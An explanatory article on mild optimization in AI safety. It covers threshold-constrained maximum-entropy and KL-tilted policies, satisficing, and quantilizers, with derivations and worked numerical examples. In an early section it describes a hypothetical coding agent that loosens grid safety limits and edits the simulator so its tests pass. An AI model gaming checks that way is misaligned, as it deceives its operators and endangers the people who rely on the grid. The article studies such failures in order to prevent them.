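# Maximum-entropy policies subject to a performance threshold as mild optimization

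## Why does a performance threshold need a second objective?

A performance threshold needs a second objective because an agent can usually meet the threshold in many ways, and the threshold doesn't determine which one it uses. A maximum-entropy policy subject to a performance threshold is a rule for choosing actions as randomly as possible while still earning at least a fixed score on average. AI safety researchers consider such policies a candidate for mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In a variant, the second objective is similarity to a trusted pattern of behaviour, such as what a person would do, and the agent follows the policy closest to that pattern among those that score well enough.

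### Proxies

An AI agent's score is usually a proxy, a performance measure U that stands in for preferences too complicated to write down. The proxy can be a simple count, such as the number of software tests that pass, or a neural network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of outcomes, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy objective is to have few outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and the outage count falls. It then modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The grid now scores better than ever on the proxy but is at serious risk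 of a catastrophic blackout. The operators could fix this flaw in the proxy once they noticed it, but there are too many possible flaws to list and fix in advance.

The danger here comes from competence, since an agent taking random actions on the same codebase would struggle to get a single change accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model, where a highly capable maximizer is safe only if its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want, while random behaviour is useless but harmless. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of another, which is far from true of human preferences. They show that a bound of the same form holds when similar outcomes share a value, but leave richer kinds of generalization to later work.

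In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat such failures as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal stops tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. The size of the failure depends on how strongly they optimize. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team somewhat worse than the correlation between height and skill had suggested. A much stronger search can go beyond the range of cases in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Demski and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and they find it especially worrying because the proxy may keep working under weak optimization, giving no warning that it will fail when the search goes further. This gives some reason to hope that an agent that optimized U less strongly would stay where U is still a decent guide.

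### Painting one car pink

In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a request to paint one car pink. The person asking expects the AI to paint one car and stop, not to fill galaxies with pink cars or spend resources improving the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same aim as getting a system to pursue its goals "without trying too hard", so that it will probably do a fairly good job but won't look for the cleverest possible plan. Many AI systems of the time met that description only because they were weak, and the paper warns that this kind of mildness would fade as capabilities grew. Game designers already impose mildness when they limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent may search, so that people can enjoy playing against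 it. A general version is harder because there was no agreed measure of how hard a system is optimizing, and designers cannot easily penalize what they cannot measure. An agent already computes its expected score, however, so a threshold on that score is an obvious thing to try.

### Three meanings of satisficing

Settling for enough is usually called "satisficing", but people use the word loosely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for AI that satisfices instead of optimizing, where satisficing means meeting needs within limits, for instance through budgets on computing power. Such budgets restrict an agent's resources without changing its decision rule. Three different proposals that do change the decision rule are also called satisficing, and only one of them is the starting point for maximum-entropy policies.

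**Maximizing a capped utility.** Suppose the agent has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot be certain that the first car is pink, so a second pink car is still useful as insurance. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers a plan with probability 0.9999 to one with probability 0.999. This gives it a reason to buy spare paint, then a reserve car, then instruments to check the colour and more instruments to check those. According to Arbital, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg of energy, the agent's preferences favour using up all the energy in the universe. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar agent that is told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips and uses everything it has to make sure of the number.

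This agent may follow any policy whose expected score is at least a threshold τ, say 0.95. The capped agent limited each score before averaging, so it could always gain a little by making success more probable. This agent applies its threshold to the average itself and gains nothing by going above 0.95, so it is permitted to paint the car and stop.

An agent whose only objective is to meet a performance threshold may choose any plan that meets it, however extreme. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets it, as Arbital points out, and so might a plan to build a second agent that maximizes. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that such an agent in effect maximizes g(E[U]), where E[U] is the expected score and g is a step function equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because g never decreases,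 a policy with a higher expected score never ranks below one with a lower expected score. So the agent accepts whatever a maximizer would choose, provided it accepts any policy at all.

Armstrong considers adding an upper limit, so that the expected score has to fall within a range. This excludes the single best policy but allows mixtures of policies. If the range is 0.85 to 0.95, an agent can get an expected score of about 0.9 by doing nothing with probability 0.1 and otherwise carrying out an extreme plan that is nearly certain to succeed. This is hardly safer than always carrying out the extreme plan.

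Satisficing originally meant stopping at the first acceptable option. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces this meaning to 1955, when Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to describe how people with limited knowledge and computing ability make decisions. A person selling a house sets an acceptance price, perhaps $15,000, and takes the first offer above it, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10²⁴ variations, but found that a player could search for a "good" move, rather than the best one, by examining fewer than 100.

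Simon also saw that a threshold does not pick out a single answer. He drew a comparison with linear programming, where one can either test whether a plan is feasible or look for the optimal plan. Requiring the pay-off to exceed some amount only adds another feasibility constraint, which many plans may satisfy. He needed a further rule to get a unique choice, and he used the order of search. Outside events determine that order for the house seller, but Simon conceded that there was no theory to predict it for the chess player.

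This gap matters little when a person is selling a house, but it might matter a good deal with a capable AI planner. Nick Bostrom suggested building AI agents that satisfice, and Taylor and colleagues reply that this works if the agent comes across easy strategies before extreme ones. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first strategy it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the threshold. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. A search could plausibly reach that plan early because it is short and simple.

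### Policies, entropy and divergence

The proposals for closing the gap use a few quantities from probability theory. Suppose an agent can get a pink car either by painting one by hand or by building an automated factory that produces thousands of them.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. With one situation and two actions, a single number p, the probability of building the factory, describes the policy. An agent with p = 0.1 paints by hand nine times in ten.

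A base distribution γ is a reference distribution that assigns probabilities to the same actions in a way the designer has some reason to trust. If people who wanted a pink car would paint it by hand 99 times in 100 and build a factory once, a γ based on human behavior gives building the factory a probability of 0.01.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. The formula is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a),

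where the sum runs over the actions a and the unit is the bit. An even split between hand and factory has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two options allow. A split of 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits, and a certain choice has 0. This is action entropy: it counts only the agent's own choice in a single situation, and ignores any luck in how the painting then goes.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy departs from the base distribution. It is the average log ratio between the two sets of probabilities, taken under the policy:

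KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log₂ (π(a)/γ(a)).

For two options, where the factory has probability p under the policy and q under the base, the divergence is p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If q = 0.01, the divergence is 0.21 bits for a policy that builds the factory one time in ten, 2.33 bits for one that builds it half the time, and 6.64 bits for one that always builds it. The divergence is zero only when the policy matches the base, and it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that has none under the base. If the base gives all options equal probability, the divergence equals the maximum possible entropy minus the policy's entropy, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the policy's entropy.

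### The proposal

A secondary objective determines which policy to use among those whose expected proxy score is at least the threshold τ. This objective can be to maximize entropy or to minimize KL divergence from the base distribution.

For example, suppose painting by hand yields a pink car with probability 0.90 and, for simplicity, the factory always yields one. If the policy chooses the factory with probability p, the expected score is 0.90 + 0.10p. Any p of at least 0.1 therefore meets a threshold of 0.91.

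| Decision rule | Probability of building the factory | Expected score | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize U | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Accept any policy scoring at least 0.91 | anything from 0.1 to 1 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0 to 1 | 0.21 to 6.64 |
| Most entropy above the threshold | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Least divergence above the threshold | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

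The threshold alone allows a policy that always builds the factory. Both secondary objectives rule that policy out, but maximizing entropy is less mild than minimizing divergence from human behavior. The maximum-entropy policy builds the factory half the time, although one time in ten would meet the threshold, because entropy does not distinguish between the two options. The minimum-divergence policy departs from human habit only as far as needed to meet the threshold.

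The entropy version has a precedent in work on human behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan model a person whose expected reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount. To avoid adding further assumptions, they use the distribution over the person's choices that has the most entropy subject to that constraint, and they call finding it the satisficing maximum-entropy problem. They use this mathematics to describe people, and an assumption that is modest for that purpose may not be safe when designing an agent.

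The divergence version is closer to existing engineering, as developers commonly keep a language model near its pretrained form during later reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues analyse a related method that penalises divergence instead of setting a threshold. Its base consists of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. They prove that if those policies differ in how good they really are, some combination of proxy and penalty strength will do better than they do, but the proof doesn't give a designer a way to find the right strength. Quantilizers address the same gap by sampling from the top fraction of a base distribution.

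### Functions of the policy and functions of the world

It is somewhat odd to fix maximization with more maximization. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, addresses this by designing agents whose goals are ranges, which it calls aspirations. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Ranges are easier to meet than maxima, and the project aims to use the resulting freedom to make its agents safer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes how to choose among the acceptable options using performance and safety criteria.

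One of the project's working hypotheses is that nobody should let a powerful agent maximize any function of the state of the world or of how the world changes over time. The hypothesis includes a possible exception for constrained entropy maximization, because entropy is a function of the agent's probabilistic policy and not of the world. The team treats this as a premise to explore, not as a finding.

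The distinction has some force. An agent can always make it slightly more probable that a car is pink by using more energy, more paint or more control over bystanders, because that probability depends on the world. The entropy of a choice between two given actions depends only on their probabilities. It cannot exceed 1 bit, which the agent reaches by tossing a fair coin to choose, so extra energy would not raise it further.

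Still, the agent now pursues its secondary objective without any mildness, which causes problems for other well-meant secondary objectives. Arbital warns that an agent told to paint a car with low impact would try as hard as possible to minimize its impact, and would exploit even a subtle flaw in the impact measure. Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a house for someone and then keeps them from moving in, since their living there would count as an impact. Entropy has no such obvious loophole when the agent chooses once from a fixed set of options. But the maximum entropy rises with the number of options, and an agent that acts over many steps can influence how many options it will have. It is unclear whether maximizing randomness, or closeness to a base distribution, stays harmless in that case.

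## What is the most random policy that still meets the threshold?

When an agent makes a single choice, a short formula gives the policy that stays closest to a base distribution while meeting the threshold. It multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's proxy score. If the base distribution is uniform, the result is the most random policy that meets the threshold.

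### Deriving the formula

Suppose the agent picks one action a from a finite list, and U(a) is the proxy score it expects from that action. The task is to minimize KL(π‖γ) over all policies π, subject to an average score Σ π(a)U(a) of at least τ and probabilities that sum to 1. If the base distribution γ already averages τ or more, the answer is γ itself, at a divergence of zero. Otherwise the agent has to depart from γ, and the method of Lagrange multipliers finds the smallest departure. It attaches a price to each constraint, here β for the score and λ for the total probability, and looks for the minimum of

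Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/γ(a)) − β(Σ π(a)U(a) − τ) + λ(Σ π(a) − 1).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

ln(π(a)/γ(a)) + 1 − βU(a) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

π(a) = γ(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ γ(a) exp(βU(a)).

This is the exponentially tilted policy. At β = 0 it equals γ, and as β grows it moves probability towards actions with higher scores. The average score rises with β, because its derivative with respect to β is the variance of the score, which cannot be negative. A designer can therefore find the right β by raising it from zero until the average reaches τ.

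A short proof by Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, shows that no other policy does as well. Let π be the tilted policy whose average score is exactly τ, and let Q be any policy that meets the threshold. Then

KL(Q‖γ) − KL(π‖γ) = KL(Q‖π) + β(E_Q[U] − τ).

Neither term on the right can be negative, and the first is zero only if Q is the same policy as π. Every other policy that meets the threshold is therefore further from γ than π is. The proof assumes that τ is below the best possible score and that scores have an upper bound. Without an upper bound, the problem may have no solution.

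If γ is uniform, it cancels and π(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Jeon, Milli and Dragan derive this policy in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* as a model of a satisficing human. They call it Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution from physics, and note that psychologists and economists already use it to model human choices.

Their constraint requires the person's expected reward to equal the threshold rather than be at least as high, so β can be negative. Someone who scores worse on average than random choice must be favoring bad options, and the formula then gives low-scoring options more probability. An agent that only has to score at least τ never needs a negative β, because it can choose uniformly whenever doing so already meets the threshold.

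### An example with four actions

Suppose an agent has four kinds of action: idling, decent work, good work, and an exploit that scores 10 on the proxy but is harmful. Under the base distribution, half of the actions are idling, which scores 0, one in 10,000 is the exploit, and the rest are decent or good work. The average score is 0.60. If the designer sets the threshold at τ = 1.5, the tilted policy has β ≈ 0.70.

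| Action | Proxy score | Base probability | Tilted probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 50% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Decent | 1 | 40% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Good | 2 | 9.99% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Exploit | 10 | 0.01% | 6.1% | 612 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the divergence of a tilted policy as β times its average score, minus ln Z(β). Here the divergence is 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits, since a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.

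That number is small, but the largest probability ratio is 612, meaning the policy makes some action 612 times as likely as the base distribution does. The exploit supplies 0.61 of the 1.5 points of average score, about two fifths. The agent could reach 1.5 without the exploit by doing good work 57% of the time, decent work 36% and nothing 7%, but that policy has a higher divergence, 0.82 nats. Minimizing divergence therefore favors some use of the exploit, because moving 6% of the probability onto a rare action with a very high score adds less divergence than moving half of it onto good work.

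The maximum-entropy policy does worse. A uniform choice among the four actions averages 3.25, well above the threshold, so the agent picks each action, including the exploit, a quarter of the time. If the average had to equal exactly 1.5, as in the model of the satisficing human, β would be about −0.17 and the exploit's probability would be 6.7%.

### Raising the threshold

| Threshold τ | β | Probability of the exploit | Divergence (nats) |
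|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or lower | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.5% | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 6.1% | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 11% | 0.82 |
| 5.0 | 0.98 | 44% | 3.49 |
| 9.0 | 1.24 | 89% | 7.85 |
| approaching 10 | grows without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 9.21 |

**The policy's average performance is exactly τ** whenever τ is above the base distribution's average, because any further gain would require more divergence from that distribution. The agent can still score very high on a particular occasion; with τ = 1.5, it scores 10 about one time in sixteen.

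**If γ already meets τ, the agent follows γ.** It is then exactly as safe as the base distribution and uses the exploit one time in 10,000. Gourabathina and colleagues use this property in an image generator. For each prompt, their software starts four images, roughly previews them, and has a separate model score how well the previews match the prompt. It then looks for the smallest β that raises the average score to a target. Easy prompts need little or no tilting, and hard ones need more. They aim for better images rather than mildness, however, and the software finally returns the highest-scoring of the four.

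**The agent approaches a maximizer as τ nears the best possible score.** In the example, it then uses the exploit almost every time. Any threshold above 2, even one far below the best possible score, requires some use of the exploit, because honest work never scores higher than 2. A designer who does not know how well honest work can score might set such a threshold by accident.

If several actions tie for the best score, the limit is the base distribution restricted to those actions, which is at least more varied than a single choice. But a trained model may not reach this limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) demonstrates this with a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, where a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. In the model, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the model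 cannot represent the ideal distribution over all nine. As Dymetman increased the pressure to pass, the model put 99.6% of its probability on one sequence.

### Threshold, budget and penalty

Many developers who use KL divergence limit or penalize it instead of setting a performance threshold. Some maximize the expected score subject to a divergence of at most ε. Others maximize the expected score minus KL(π‖γ)/β, which is the usual form in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Both methods also produce the exponentially tilted policy.

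For the penalty, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a proof that takes one line. For any policy μ,

E_μ[U] − KL(μ‖γ)/β = (ln Z(β) − KL(μ‖π))/β,

where π is the tilted policy. Since μ appears on the right only in its divergence from π, the best choice is μ = π. For the budget, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) verifies that the solution is a tilted policy whose β makes the divergence equal to ε, provided the budget is small enough to constrain the agent.

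In the four-action example, a threshold of 1.5, a budget of 0.45 nats and a penalty with β = 0.70 all give the same four probabilities. Dymetman shows that this equivalence holds in general for bounded scores. Each threshold τ between the base distribution's average score and the best possible score corresponds to exactly one β and one budget ε, and all three rise together. β is also the rate at which ε rises with τ, so at τ = 1.5, raising the average by another 0.1 requires about 0.07 more nats.

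For a single choice with everything known in advance, an agent that does "just enough" to meet a performance threshold can be the same as one that maximizes reward with a KL penalty. The two methods differ when a designer picks the threshold or penalty weight once and reuses it after the task, the base distribution or the proxy has changed.

Dymetman considers a pass-or-fail proxy and base models of different strength. To reach a 90% pass rate, β has to be about 4.4 if the base model passes 10% of the time, 2.2 if it passes half the time, and 0 if it already passes 90% of the time. The same formulas show what each method does if the designer sets it up for the middle case and then leaves it alone:

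| Setting left alone | Base passes 10% | Base passes 50% | Base passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, τ = 0.9 | 90% pass, 1.76 nats | 90% pass, 0.37 nats | 90% pass, 0 nats |
| Budget, ε = 0.37 nats | 43% pass, 0.37 nats | 90% pass, 0.37 nats | 100% pass, 0.11 to 0.37 nats |
| Penalty, β = 2.2 | 50% pass, 0.51 nats | 90% pass, 0.37 nats | 99% pass, 0.07 nats |

The threshold holds performance constant and lets the divergence grow as large as necessary. This is right when the base is strong, because the agent then leaves it alone. It is more worrying when the base is weak or the task is hard, because nothing limits how far the agent will depart from trusted behavior to reach its target. A budget limits that departure but sets no score at which the agent can stop, so the agent scores as high as it can within the budget. In the bottom-right part of the budget row, the agent passes every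 time without using the whole budget. Many policies then tie, and the designer again needs a secondary objective to choose among them. The penalty holds neither the score nor the divergence constant.

The units of the proxy matter too. Doubling every score in the four-action example preserves the ranking of the actions and the ratios between their scores. With a fixed budget, the policy doesn't change, and the exploit's probability stays at 6.1%. With τ still at 1.5, the threshold is easier to meet, and the probability falls to 0.15%. With β still at 0.70, it rises to 97%. Adding a constant to every score changes the policy only when the threshold is held fixed. The value of β means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier car-painting example, where the two options differ by 0.1 in expected score, the minimum-divergence policy has a β of about 24.

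Engineers ran into this problem long before anyone proposed the threshold for mild optimization. *Trust-PCL* (2017), a reinforcement learning method for continuous control, reports that a penalty weight needs tuning for each environment and again during training, because rewards change as the agent improves. It instead lets the user set a divergence limit and calculates an approximate penalty weight from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a cruder method that measures how far each update moves the policy from its previous version and, for example, halves the penalty weight if this divergence is well below target. This controls the size of each step but not the total distance from a trusted base.

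A designer could adjust β in the same way to hold the average score at τ. For a pass-or-fail proxy, Dymetman suggests estimating the base model's pass rate from a batch of samples and calculating β from that. The estimate is harder to get in the four-action example, because a thousand samples from the base distribution would probably contain no exploit. The designer would then calculate a β of about 1.85, the value that gives an average of 1.5 without the exploit. At that β, the true policy would choose the exploit more than 99% of the time.

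### A threshold that every action must meet

So far the threshold has applied to the average, which lets an agent balance idle actions against very high scores. A stricter rule requires every action the agent might take to score at least τ. The policy closest to γ is then γ conditioned on passing: delete the actions that fail and scale up the rest in proportion. If A is the total base probability of the passing actions, any policy Q that uses only those actions satisfies

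KL(Q‖γ) = KL(Q‖γ conditioned on passing) + ln(1/A),

and the right-hand side is smallest when Q is the conditioned distribution.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat both kinds of rule in one framework. For example, they might require every text from a language model to be about sports, which is a pointwise rule, and half of the texts to mention a female character, which is a distributional rule. They then look for the distribution closest to the original model that satisfies both. A filter is enough if all the rules are pointwise, but distributional rules require the exponential weights.

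In the four-action example with τ = 1.5, only good work and the exploit pass. Filtering gives good work a probability of 99.9% and the exploit 0.1%, as would a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The exploit is about 60 times less likely than under the tilted policy, even though the filtered policy's divergence from the base distribution is five times as large, at 2.30 nats. Filtering preserves the base distribution's odds among the actions that pass, so scoring 10 instead of 2 doesn't make an exploit more likely. The tilted policy multiplies the exploit's odds relative to good work by about 275. Filtering also limits the increase in any action's probability to a factor of 1/A, which is 10 here.

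Such a policy is easy to carry out when passing actions are reasonably common. The agent draws actions from γ until one passes, then takes it. This is Simon's satisficer, who takes the first acceptable option, except that Simon's theory left the order of search open and here γ supplies it. In this example the agent would examine ten options on average.

Requiring every action to meet the threshold can be less mild than requiring it on average, because filtering is mild only when the base distribution contains plenty of ordinary ways to pass. If τ rises to 3, only the exploit passes, so the filtered agent chooses it every time, while a tilted policy that only has to average 3 chooses it about 22% of the time. In the car example, painting by hand falls just short of the threshold, so a rule for every action would force the agent to build the factory every time instead of one time in ten.

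### Maximizing reward above an entropy floor

Existing maximum-entropy methods in reinforcement learning often swap the objective and the constraint of the threshold problem. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that maximizes expected reward while keeping the agent's action entropy at or above a floor. The floor applies to the average over situations, so the agent can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where the best action is uncertain.

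An earlier version of the algorithm added an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, called the temperature, which plays the role of 1/β. The temperature had to be tuned for each task, because the size of the rewards varies between tasks and changes as the agent learns. With a floor on entropy, the temperature becomes a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to walk in about two hours, and could then handle slopes and steps that were not part of its training.

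Haarnoja and colleagues want randomness because it helps an agent explore and makes it robust, but they still want as much reward as possible. For a single choice, an entropy floor is the same as a divergence budget around a uniform base distribution, so it doesn't set a level of reward that counts as enough. In the four-action example, where entropy can be at most 2 bits, an agent with a floor of 1 bit would choose the exploit about 81% of the time and score 8.3 on average. Even a quite random agent may therefore not be optimizing mildly.

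In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" in a controlled environment, without any task reward, so that it can later help another agent learn safely. One version of the guide maximizes its action entropy subject to a limit on the expected cost of unsafe behavior. This resembles the threshold problem, except that the policy must keep cost low instead of performance high. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy can have high entropy and still explore very little, especially when states and actions are continuous. They therefore add a reward for moving to states far from the current one, so the guide's objective depends on the states it reaches as well as the randomness of its actions.

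## How does a quantilizer differ, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer differs from an exponentially tilted policy because it caps how much more likely any single action can become. It ranks actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. The quantilizer's main guarantee follows from this cap. If the proxy omits some harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ. The tilted policy has no such cap, and in the four-action example it made a harmful exploit 612 times as likely as under γ.

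Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer. An imperfect proxy might give a high score to a plan that lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A maximizer would follow that plan if nothing scored higher, but a quantilizer would be less likely to follow it if the plan is very improbable under γ.

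A q-quantilizer assigns probability γ(a)/q to each action a that scores above a cutoff and zero to each action that scores below it. Actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer follows γ, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under γ.

### The bound on hidden costs

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the proxy leaves out. Since a quantilizer never gives an action more than γ(a)/q,

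E_π[c] = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

If following γ has an expected cost of $100, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most $1,000 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. This bound holds for every non-negative cost, so the designer doesn't have to know what the proxy left out.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a policy π has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost, then π(a) cannot exceed γ(a)/q for any action a. If it did, a cost incurred only by that action would be more than 1/q times as large in expectation under π as under γ. The cost guarantee is therefore equivalent to capping each action's probability at γ(a)/q.

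The best policy under those caps is the q-quantilizer. It gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so moving some of that probability to the better action would raise the policy's score.

Ryan Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this result counts against some common ways of combining imitation with optimization. For example, an agent might choose the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behavior. If the actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability under γ, so the agent's expected hidden cost has no upper limit.

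### The same threshold with a different measure of closeness

One can also fix the performance threshold τ instead of q, and then choose the largest q that meets it. A larger q lowers the maximum ratio of the quantilizer's probabilities to γ's, so among all policies that meet the threshold, this quantilizer is the closest to γ as measured by that ratio. The tilted policy is the closest as measured by KL divergence.

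In the four-action example, idling scores 0, decent work 1, good work 2 and the exploit 10. For q between 0.1 and 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of the probability on the exploit and good work and part of the probability on decent work, and its average score is 1 + 0.1008/q. The average reaches the threshold of 1.5 at q ≈ 0.20. The agent then does decent work and good work about half the time each, never idles, and takes the exploit 0.05% of the time.

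The quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is 0.91 nats, about twice the tilted policy's 0.45. It rises to 1.60 nats if the agent uses tiny differences in score to keep only the best of the decent actions, instead of treating them all alike. Although the tilted policy is closer to γ in KL divergence, it is more than 120 times as likely as the quantilizer to take the exploit.

These measures differ in how they treat the ratio r(a) = π(a)/γ(a), the factor by which the policy makes an action more likely. KL divergence is the average of ln r under the policy, so a 612-fold increase counts as only 6.4. Chi-squared divergence is Σ (π(a) − γ(a))²/γ(a), which equals the average of r under the policy, minus 1. A 612-fold increase therefore counts in full, but only in proportion to how often the agent takes the action. The quantilizer's measure is the largest r of any action, however rare.

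| Policy that scores 1.5 with the least… | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (tilted policy) | 6.1% | 0.45 | 37.7 | 612 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.32% | 0.89 | 2.02 | 32 |
| Largest ratio (quantilizer) | 0.05% | 0.91 | 2.10 | 5.0 |

These measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey. For an order α, the divergence is

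D_α(π‖γ) = ln(Σ π(a)^α γ(a)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and as α approaches infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The divergence never decreases as α rises, so a cap on the largest ratio also limits the KL and chi-squared divergences, but a small KL divergence does not bound the largest ratio. Researchers use the infinite-order divergence in robust and risk-sensitive problems because it controls worst-case likelihood ratios, according to *Information from coincidences* (2026).

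The orders agree in one case, when a policy is γ conditioned on a set of actions with total probability q. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the policy's divergence is then ln(1/q) at every order. For q = 0.20, this gives the earlier figure of about 1.60 nats.

If γ is uniform, a quantilizer minimizes the probability of its most likely action, subject to meeting the threshold. This maximizes min-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, so the quantilizer is also a maximum-entropy policy. The tilted policy maximizes Shannon entropy, the usual measure.

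### Rare events

The difference between the measures grows as the dangerous action becomes rarer. Let p be the probability under γ that the agent takes an action in a set E, such as the set of all exploits. The largest ratio of the quantilizer's probability to γ's is the same for sets of actions as for single actions (*Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables*, 2022), so a q-quantilizer takes an action in E with probability at most p/q.

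A KL budget of K nats gives a much weaker limit. Sorting the actions into "E" and "not E" cannot increase the divergence, a property that van Erven and Harremoës prove for every order. If the policy gives E a probability of x, then

K ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≥ x ln(1/p) − ln 2.

The last step uses the fact that a choice between two outcomes has an entropy of at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

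x ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The same sorting argument for chi-squared divergence gives x ≤ p + √(χ²p(1 − p)). The limits below use each policy's divergence as calculated in the four-action example.

| Probability of E under γ | Limit with a largest ratio of 5.0 | Limit with χ² = 2.02 | Limit with 0.45 nats of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 16 |
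| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 24 |

If an exploit becomes 100 million times rarer under γ, the quantilizer's limit falls by the same factor, while the KL limit only falls to a third of its earlier value. The KL limits are somewhat loose. If an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL limit is 12%, but a policy with a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from γ can give the exploit a probability of at most about 7.9%. But the tilted policy gives it 6.1%, which isn't far below that maximum.

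### Which errors each measure guards against

An agent that fully trusts its utility function has no reason to randomize, because a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an online essay by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, argues that randomizing makes sense when the agent knows its proxy utility function is wrong but doesn't know where.

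Suppose the agent knows only that the average error under γ is at most ε, meaning E_γ|U − V| ≤ ε, where V is the true utility. In the worst case, all the error falls on whichever action the policy has made likelier by the largest factor. The policy's true expected utility could then be as low as

E_π[U] − ε × (largest probability ratio).

A quantilizer maximizes this worst case. Committing to a single high-scoring action would be risky, because the entire error could sit there.

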